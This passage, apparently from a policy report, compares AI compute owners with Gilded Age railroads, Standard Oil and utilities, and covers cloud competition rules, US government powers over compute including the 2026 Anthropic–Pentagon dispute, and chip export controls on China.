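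The company was less powerful than its enemies claimed. In 1897, federal engineers put the Los Angeles harbor at San Pedro instead of Huntington's preferred site at Santa Monica. Congress also refused to let the Central Pacific delay repaying its debts to the government, and an 1899 settlement required it to repay about $59 million within ten years.

California limited the Southern Pacific Railroad's influence mainly by changing state elections. A 1909 law required parties to choose candidates in primaries instead of at conventions, where bosses could sell blocks of delegates. Hiram Johnson won the 1910 Republican primary and then the governorship by promising to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics. The next year the state gave its railroad commission real authority over rates, and voters gained the power to pass laws directly and recall officials. The company lost most of its hold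 on the state government, though it still owned its tracks.

### Western Union and the 1876 election

Western Union carried the great majority of American telegrams in the 1870s and was closely allied with the Associated Press, which supplied newspapers with national news. Under the bargain Menahem Blondheim describes in *News over the Wires* (1994), the Associated Press got cheap, fast transmission, its newspapers agreed not to use competing telegraph companies, and Western Union stayed out of the news business. This prevented new telegraph companies from winning the newspapers' business and new press agencies from matching the Associated Press's costs.

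In 1876, William Henry Smith, the head of the Western Associated Press, advised his friend Rutherford Hayes and promoted him for the Republican presidential nomination. Critics accused the agency of slanting its election coverage. Western Union's president was also a Republican, and some historians believe the company let Hayes's allies read Democrats' telegrams while the result was in dispute.

Smith's surviving letters to Hayes are strong evidence that the two were friends and that Smith helped him politically. The evidence that telegrams were leaked is more circumstantial, and nobody can show that either Smith's help or the leaks affected the outcome. Twenty disputed electoral votes decided the election, and a special commission gave them to Hayes by eight votes to seven.

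Congress considered dozens of bills for a government telegraph over the following decades and passed none. Western Union lost ground to the Postal Telegraph company and then to the telephone. In 1910, Congress put telegraph and telephone companies under the federal railroad regulator. In 1945, the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let members block competing newspapers from joining.

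### Railroad rebates and Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, a refiner that owned no railroads, could use the railroads' power against its rivals. In January 1872, three railroads agreed to raise their rates for oil and pay part of the money to the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners that Rockefeller helped lead. Carrying a barrel of crude oil to Cleveland would cost 80 cents. Members would get back 40 cents on each barrel they shipped and would also receive 40 cents on each barrel that anyone else shipped.

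Suppose a member and an outsider each sent 1,000 barrels:

outsider's cost = 1,000 × $0.80 = $800

member's cost = $800 − $400 − $400 = $0

Oil producers refused to sell to the group, the railroads gave up the plan before it took effect, and Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter that spring. But in the weeks when the plan seemed imminent, Standard had bought 22 of its 26 Cleveland competitors. By 1879, Standard refined about 90% of the country's oil.

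Economists still argue over how much the railroads' help mattered to Standard Oil. Some of Standard's discounts reflected real savings, because it could promise the railroads full trains every day, but a payment to Standard on a competitor's barrel can't be explained that way. In *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996), Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argue that the railroads helped Standard become a monopoly because Standard, in return, divided its shipments among them in agreed shares, which kept them from undercutting one another.

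Standard also spent some of its profits on politics. In 1900, its executive John Archbold sent Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio more than $40,000. Archbold also wrote to Foraker about bills that Standard wanted stopped. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst revealed this in 1908 by publicizing letters stolen from Archbold. Foraker said the money was for legal work, but the scandal ended his Senate career.

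### Common carriage

Lawmakers responded to the railroads with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which applied an old rule from English law to interstate railroads. The rule required a common carrier, such as a ferry or a stagecoach line, to charge a reasonable price and accept any customer who could pay, unless it had a good reason to refuse. The Act banned secret rebates, required railroads to publish their rates and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the law.

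Federal railroad regulation was weak at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the Interstate Commerce Commission couldn't set rates, and by 1905 the railroads had won 15 of the 16 Supreme Court cases about its orders. In 1903 Congress made it illegal for shippers to accept rebates, and in 1906 it gave the commission power to set maximum rates. The Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, under a separate antitrust law. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, partly because competitors had found oil in Texas.

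Two of the railroad rules would matter a great deal to AI developers if applied to compute. The 1906 law stopped railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so a railroad could no longer own a coal mine and favor it over other mines on its line. The commission also decided how railroads should divide coal cars among mines during shortages. In 1910, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a railroad count the cars carrying its own fuel when calculating each mine's share. Anthropic has warned its investors that its cloud suppliers could similarly put their own needs first in a shortage.

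### Samuel Insull and the electric utilities

Samuel Insull built Chicago's electric monopoly and then a group of companies that operated in more than 30 states. He had asked for state regulation as early as 1898. A state commission would set his prices, but it would also protect him from competitors and from city politicians who could threaten to cancel his permits.

He controlled his empire through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. Suppose each company raises half its money by selling voting shares and the rest from bonds and nonvoting shares. Half of the voting shares, plus one, are enough for control, and they cost about a quarter of the company's capital. If an owner stacks three holding companies above a $256 million power company, the cost of control is:

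$256 million × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = $1 million

By 1932, eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity business. State commissions struggled to regulate them because a power company in one state could pay inflated fees to a parent company in another and then ask for higher rates to cover those fees.

Insull also gave $125,000, more than $2 million in today's money, to the 1926 US Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who was then chairman of the Illinois commission that set electricity rates. Smith won, but a Senate investigation had uncovered the payments, and the Senate refused to seat him. The evidence for the payments is very strong, but it doesn't prove that Smith's commission set higher rates in return. Forrest McDonald's biography, *Insull* (1962), defends Insull partly by arguing that his companies made electricity much cheaper.

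His holding companies collapsed under their debts in 1932, which made reform easier. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited most groups to a single connected system and to two layers of holding companies. The utilities fought the bill hard, and a Senate inquiry found that agents of one company had sent Congress telegrams signed with names copied from a town directory. The utilities got the bill softened but couldn't stop it, and it remained law until Congress repealed it in 2005.

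### A monopoly with little political control

These cases are famous because the companies abused their position, so judging by them would overstate how often a monopoly leads to political power. IBM is a useful contrast because it rented out an early form of compute. In a 1952 lawsuit, the US government alleged that IBM owned more than 90% of the country's tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data on punched cards. IBM leased the machines and refused to sell them. Insurance companies, banks and the Social Security system depended on them.

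Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, was friendly with Presidents Roosevelt and Eisenhower. Roosevelt's administration still pursued an antitrust case against the company and won it in the Supreme Court in 1936. A second case, filed in 1952, ended in 1956, under Eisenhower, with an agreement that required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them and to license its patents. A third case began in 1969 and lasted 13 years before the Reagan administration dropped it. By then, cheaper computers were already taking business from IBM.

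IBM may have had less reason than the railroads to build a political machine. It needed no land grants, and no state commission set its prices. Its largest customers were powerful institutions, unlike the farmers who shipped wheat on the Southern Pacific. Compute owners have customers like IBM's, but their need for building permits, electricity and export licenses makes them more like the railroads.

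### Zuckerman's comparison with AI

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, a November 2026 essay in *Prospect*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that AI could bring back the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century in America. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the US will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centers between 2025 and 2032. That equals 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

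Zuckerman argues that when an industry needs this much money, only the best-financed companies can take part, and they use their wealth to win political favors. He also compares the railroads' power to make land valuable or worthless by choosing a route with the hidden influence AI companies will have over people's choices once AI becomes the main way to find information.

The spending figures measure the size of the investment, but they don't show that it will lead to corruption. The AI boom also looks smaller in total. Its eight years at 3.63% add up to about 29% of one year's GDP, compared with about 45% for twenty years at 2.24%. Zuckerman's point about information applies mainly to the companies that build AI models. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic without deciding what Anthropic's model outputs, whereas Google owns the chips, the model and the search engine.

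Compute also differs from railroads and oil refining in ways that could make its owners weaker. The largest owner has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, far less than Standard Oil's share of refining. An AI developer in California can rent chips in Norway, whereas a farmer in the San Joaquin Valley had to use a local railroad. Track lasts for decades, but developers use leading chips to train frontier models for only about four years. A compute owner that stops investing therefore soon loses its lead, although it keeps its buildings and power connections.

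The short life of chips is less reassuring given how slowly the law responded to railroads. Thirty-four years passed between the South Improvement Company and a commission that could set railroad rates, and California took about 40 years to bring its railroad under control. An AI chip owner would replace its equipment eight or nine times in 34 years. If a company used a temporary lead to gain lasting political power, reforms that slow would come far too late.

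The biggest difference between compute and earlier infrastructure is that compute may supply labor. The Southern Pacific needed clerks, train crews, friendly editors and local party workers, and any of them could quit, strike or testify against it. If AI could do most of that work, an owner would depend on fewer people. None of the historical companies had this advantage, so their defeats are weak evidence about whether voters and courts could limit an owner that did.

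### Political spending by compute owners

Compute owners already spend heavily on politics, though the amounts are small for companies of their size. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. That was about 0.015% of its revenue. In 2025, Meta also began funding its own super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

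Some of the AI industry's political money comes from companies that mostly rent their compute. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. So the AI industry is divided, at least over regulation, in a way that California's railroad interests weren't.

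Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that public anger at data centers distracts from AI companies' wider political and financial influence. But they also observe that this opposition crosses party lines, which may make it harder for companies to protect themselves by allying with one party, as the Southern Pacific did with California's Republicans. Campaign records show who gave money but not what they received in return. It took stolen letters and lawsuits to reveal what the railroads and Standard Oil received.

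### Competition rules for cloud providers

The EU has gone furthest in making it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Under its Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, customers can switch after at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to help them move. From January 12, 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching, including for copying data out.

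These fees matter to many ordinary businesses but hardly at all to a large AI developer. At a typical bulk price of 5 cents a gigabyte, copying out 8,000 terabytes, as much data as Unit 8200 reportedly moved, would cost $400,000. That is less than 15 minutes of Anthropic's original rent to SpaceX, which was $1.25 billion a month. The Data Act also doesn't give customers any chips to move to, and providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

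The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by imposing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeeper services (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a company because its position is entrenched. It pointed to the high cost of switching and found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud provider.

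A designation would limit how far Amazon and Microsoft could favor their own products and require them to let customers move data and connect to other companies' services, as Foo reported for Reuters. They would have six months to comply. The Commission left out Google's cloud because it plays a smaller role in Europe "for now", a spokesman said in Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*. But Google owns more AI compute than any other company in the world, so rules based on the ordinary cloud market could miss it.

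The Commission had hoped to finish by November 2026. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both companies in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). By December 6 the Commission still hadn't announced a decision, though unnamed sources had told Reuters it was coming (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). A separate investigation is examining whether the law's duties suit cloud services. It is due to last 18 months, until about May 2027, and its final report should include proposals for updating the duties (IBTimes UK, 2025, *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*).

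The EU is also considering limits on which companies can handle sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes the Cloud and AI Development Act, a bill proposed in June that would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. The article argues that American companies couldn't meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require them to hand over data they store abroad. The bill might move some government spending to European providers, but it wouldn't stop Amazon from favoring its own AI products over those of its cloud customers.

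Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished its cloud investigation in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The investigation imposed no remedies, but it recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the authority write rules specific to each company.

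The United States has mostly investigated the large cloud companies. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of the deals that tie OpenAI to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. They warned that the deals could make it expensive for AI developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The commission also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the commission was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors, but it had not brought a case yet.

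None of these measures makes a cloud provider a common carrier for AI compute, because none sets rental prices or requires the provider to share scarce chips fairly between its tenants and its own AI teams. Some critics want to break up the companies instead. An essay in The Nation (2025) argues that essential services can't coexist with monopoly ownership and that the three largest providers will have to sell some of their interests. If Congress applied the 1906 railroad rule to compute, Google might have to choose between renting chips to Anthropic and building the Gemini models that compete with it.

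## Can governments command compute that private companies own?

A government can change who owns a cloud company's chips by breaking up the company, or it can leave the ownership alone and give the owner orders. Those orders may prohibit certain uses of the chips or require the owner to let the government use them. Government use takes more legal authority than a prohibition, and more cooperation from the people who run the chips.

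### What US law allows

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies use this priority power regularly, including for software. The president can also force a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so its limits are largely untested.

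Suppose a cloud company has rented out all 100,000 of its chips, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 30,000. The company would have to take them from its customers. The Defense Production Act shields companies from damages for obeying such orders, so the customers probably couldn't recover their losses. An executive who willfully refused could face a year in prison.

The act may apply more easily to compute than to models. Under the usual rules, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks this could help a developer resist a government order to retrain its model, because the retrained model looks like a new product. A cloud company would struggle to make the same argument, since it already rents chips by the hour to anyone who pays.

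A federal order can take effect quickly. On March 13, 2026, the Department of Energy ordered the oil company Sable to give priority to moving oil through a disused California pipeline. Oil was flowing within days for the first time in over a decade, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank. California sued Sable for trespassing on state property, and Sable asked a federal court to confirm that the order freed it from state law. Sable had long wanted to restart the pipeline, so the case doesn't show what happens when an owner resists. A data center owner in a dispute with a state might welcome a similar order.

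Congress has to renew the act periodically, and most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend those powers for five years and add conditions on priority and allocation orders.

Seizing a data center outright would be harder. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and told the companies' presidents to stay and run them for the government. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he lacked the authority. Congress could give a president that authority, as it had before Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in 1917, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. The Communications Act already lets a president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat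 of one, though it is unsettled whether a data center counts as such a facility.

The government also has gentler means. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses. No federal law requires a license to run a data center or train a model, but a company that needs export licenses or government contracts has reason to cooperate.

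### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to AI models.

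The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Online services don't usually check their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now need a way to do so.

The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government lifted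 the order on June 30, after 18 days.

The order worked without any control over chips. A letter to Anthropic was enough because only Anthropic could decide who used its new models, and its older models kept running. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, thousands of people might have had copies, and no single company could have withdrawn it. The government would then have had to go to the owners of large data centers, who could have stopped only large-scale use. Ownership of compute would also have mattered if Anthropic had refused, since officials could have turned to the companies it rents compute from.

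### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the two measures contradicted each other, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security and the act would treat it as essential. Rozenshtein argued at the time that Hegseth didn't need to win in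 court if the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give in.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

Hegseth's ban, read literally, would have forced Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main compute suppliers, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which buys cloud services from both. Nothing in the public record suggests that either company stopped supplying Anthropic. Both companies' new investments in Anthropic became public in April, although a judge had suspended the ban by then. Still, a government that buys as much as the American one could try to cut off a developer's compute just by threatening its suppliers' government contracts.

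Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a "secondary boycott" by contractors. The law he relied on covers only certain national security systems and concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage them.

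The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a copy once the military had it, and no one disputed this. The Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. A government with its own copy of a model and enough chips to run it therefore depends on the developer mainly for upgrades.

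Anthropic lost its other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic argued that the act was meant for hostile states and other saboteurs. The majority held that the act doesn't require bad intent, so Anthropic could be a risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson objected that any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon found unreasonable would then count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could allow the act to be used to coerce suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the court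 for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

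For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the Pentagon's full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. It could probably have survived that, since it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, but many smaller companies would have had to settle.

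### China and the host countries

China's government is in a stronger position to command companies. A 2017 law requires all organizations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property for national defense. Companies also have to accommodate Communist Party committees. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them. The following April, they fined his other company, Alibaba, $2.8 billion, and Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty.

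Chinese officials also influence which chips data centers use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. They have less control over computing abroad. The government can tell a Chinese company what to run on a cluster the company rents in Malaysia, but the cluster's owner may have to follow Malaysian and American rules about whether to keep renting it out.

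Washington and Beijing can both act against a company overnight, but they differ more in what the company can do afterward. Anthropic sued, won one of its cases and kept criticizing the Pentagon in public, while Ma largely disappeared from public view for months.

A country that hosts foreign-owned data centers can usually shut them down, because it controls the land and the power supply. Using them is harder. If Norway seized the cluster in the earlier example, the American operator could withdraw its engineers and lock the software that manages the chips, and Norway might have trouble getting spare parts.

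The Netherlands ran into a similar problem with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over the company's decisions because it feared the owner would move Nexperia's technology to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks. They had legal authority over the company but couldn't control its Chinese operations.

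### Are large owners a counterweight to the state?

On one view, a few big owners of compute act as a counterweight to the state. Governments own little AI compute, so a president who wanted to replace disobedient officials with AI would probably need chips from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and any of them could refuse. These companies can afford years of litigation, and the public would notice if the government attacked them. A neocloud with a large loan to repay couldn't hold out nearly as long.

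This protection has a drawback, because executives who can block a president who is breaking the law may also be able to block one who is carrying out a lawful policy that voters chose. Hegseth had a point when he told Anthropic that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

The opposing argument is that concentrated ownership makes a takeover easier, because the same president would need to win over or frighten very few people. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own just over half of the world's AI compute, and all three are headquartered in the United States. Russia's government did something similar with television in 2000 and 2001, when it gained control of two of the three main national channels by pressuring two businessmen, Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky.

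American phone companies are a closer comparison, since they also owned infrastructure that the government wanted to use. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, AT&T and other large carriers gave the National Security Agency customers' calling records without court orders. Qwest refused because it doubted the program was legal, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. Its refusal protected its own customers, but the program went ahead with the other carriers. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped with the surveillance.

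Spreading the chips among more owners wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a ruler needs more than half of a country's compute, and each owner decides independently whether to obey:

| Chance that each owner obeys | Ruler's chance with 3 equal owners | Ruler's chance with 1,000 equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 35% | Almost 0% |

Dispersing compute among a thousand owners instead of three makes the outcome depend on what most owners would do rather than on a few people's choices. This protects the public only if most small owners would refuse the government or it couldn't reach them all. In practice, owners also watch one another. By the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which Rozenshtein says left Anthropic isolated.

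The counterweight argument would be stronger if large owners refused legally doubtful orders more often than small ones, and if competitors supported a company that refused. The record from 2026 is mixed. Technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

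If owners give in to informal requests or obey doubtful orders without going to court, that suggests governments can easily take control of private compute. Amazon seems to have given in when a senator's staff asked about WikiLeaks. Anthropic complied with the June order the same day, even though it thought the order was a mistake. It had been willing to refuse a contract, but defying a legal order from the Commerce Department could have led to criminal charges. Large companies may therefore do little to check a government that can make its demands look lawful, unless courts step in quickly.

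No US president is publicly known to have ordered a company like Google to hand over its chips yet. If that happened, the company would have to decide whether to obey before a court could rule. Judge Lin moved fast by legal standards, and she still took 17 days from the filing of Anthropic's lawsuit to suspend the Pentagon's measures.

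## Could control of the chip supply chain give one country lasting dominance in AI?

A government can shut down a data center only if it has power over the owner, but a government that controls the supply of chips can also constrain owners outside its authority, because they all eventually need new machines. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and China has been trying to build its own versions of what it can no longer buy. Some supporters of the export controls hope the gap in compute will last long enough to decide which country leads in AI.

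### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observed that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with effective authority over a hub can gather information from it or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

One case study is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After September 11, 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran then had great trouble collecting payment for its oil.

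Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that the coercion happens "in a contained system". If the target can leave the network or build another one, the advantage shrinks. For chips, the advantage depends on how quickly China or anyone else could replace each chokepoint.

### The four chokepoints

The replacement times below are rough judgments, and they assume that the rival has plenty of money.

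| Chokepoint | Share of the market | Who has jurisdiction | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML makes all of them | The Netherlands, and the US through American parts | 5 to 15 years for China |
| Leading-edge factories and packaging | TSMC makes nearly all AI chips | Taiwan, and the US through American equipment | 3 to 5 years for Samsung or Intel, longer for China |
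| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix had over half in 2025; Samsung and Micron had nearly all the rest | South Korea and the US | 2 to 5 years for China to make it in volume |
| Chip designs and software | Nvidia's chips supplied just over 60% of the world's AI compute in early 2026 | The US | Google and Amazon already have substitutes; Huawei is 3 to 4 years behind |

ASML is the hardest to replace. It built its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's export license lapse. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the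 project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Samsung and Intel own EUV machines, so they could take over some of TSMC's work. But a new factory takes years to build, and a chip designer has to adapt its designs to each manufacturer's process. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older lithography machines that print fine patterns in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

Nvidia is the easiest supplier in the chain to replace for a company that can still buy from TSMC. Its main protection from competitors is CUDA, the software that programmers have used with its chips since 2007. Google and Amazon have shown that a rich company can design its own chips and write software for them. Huawei can do that too, but it can't use the best factories or get enough memory.

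### US export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rules covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

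In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the test for link speed and relying mainly on total processing performance, with a limit of 4,800. An H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 was therefore legal, although its fast memory made it good at inference. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. That restriction has since done more to hold back Huawei than the limits on finished chips.

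In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips across most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It stopped H20 sales to China in April, allowed them again in July, and in December approved the H200, which is almost seven times as fast by the official measure. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China and argues for keeping the controls.

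Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in its latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them in November 2026, although it still had US approval. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them for the $2.4 billion. In a single quarter, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 25 times as much compute as those chips provide.

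The rule of November 19, 2026 extends the controls to data centers that rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies. An owner can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers" that share resources over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. For example, three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed it together:

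3 × 300 × 16,000 = 14.4 million, against a limit of 12 million

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian neocloud would therefore need a license where Microsoft might not. The rule targets China, but it also gives the largest American owners an advantage over smaller foreign ones.

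American policy could change again. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over chip sales. In an unusual step, the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. To produce lasting dominance, a policy would have to survive many such disputes and several presidents.

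### How much compute does China have?

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts China's AI chip output at 1 to 4% of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. TSMC makes most of the chips counted as American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

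McGuire, whose estimates TrendForce summarizes, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even on those optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and improving its chips.

Some of Huawei's past output also depended on TSMC. In 2020 the US barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but TSMC later made about 3 million dies (the silicon pieces inside chips) for a Chinese company acting as Huawei's proxy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than the middle estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China through 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that this stock sustained Huawei's chip production through 2024 and 2025. The report projected that SMIC would have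 enough capacity to replace it, leaving memory as the main shortage.

Analysts disagree about China's progress in memory chips. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* argues that China is only one generation behind, because the Chinese company CXMT is shipping the same kind of memory in 2026 that SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, since a company can learn to make a product years before it can make enough of it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

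McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that this is three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei also admitted it can't meet demand. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so the lag is still almost three years.

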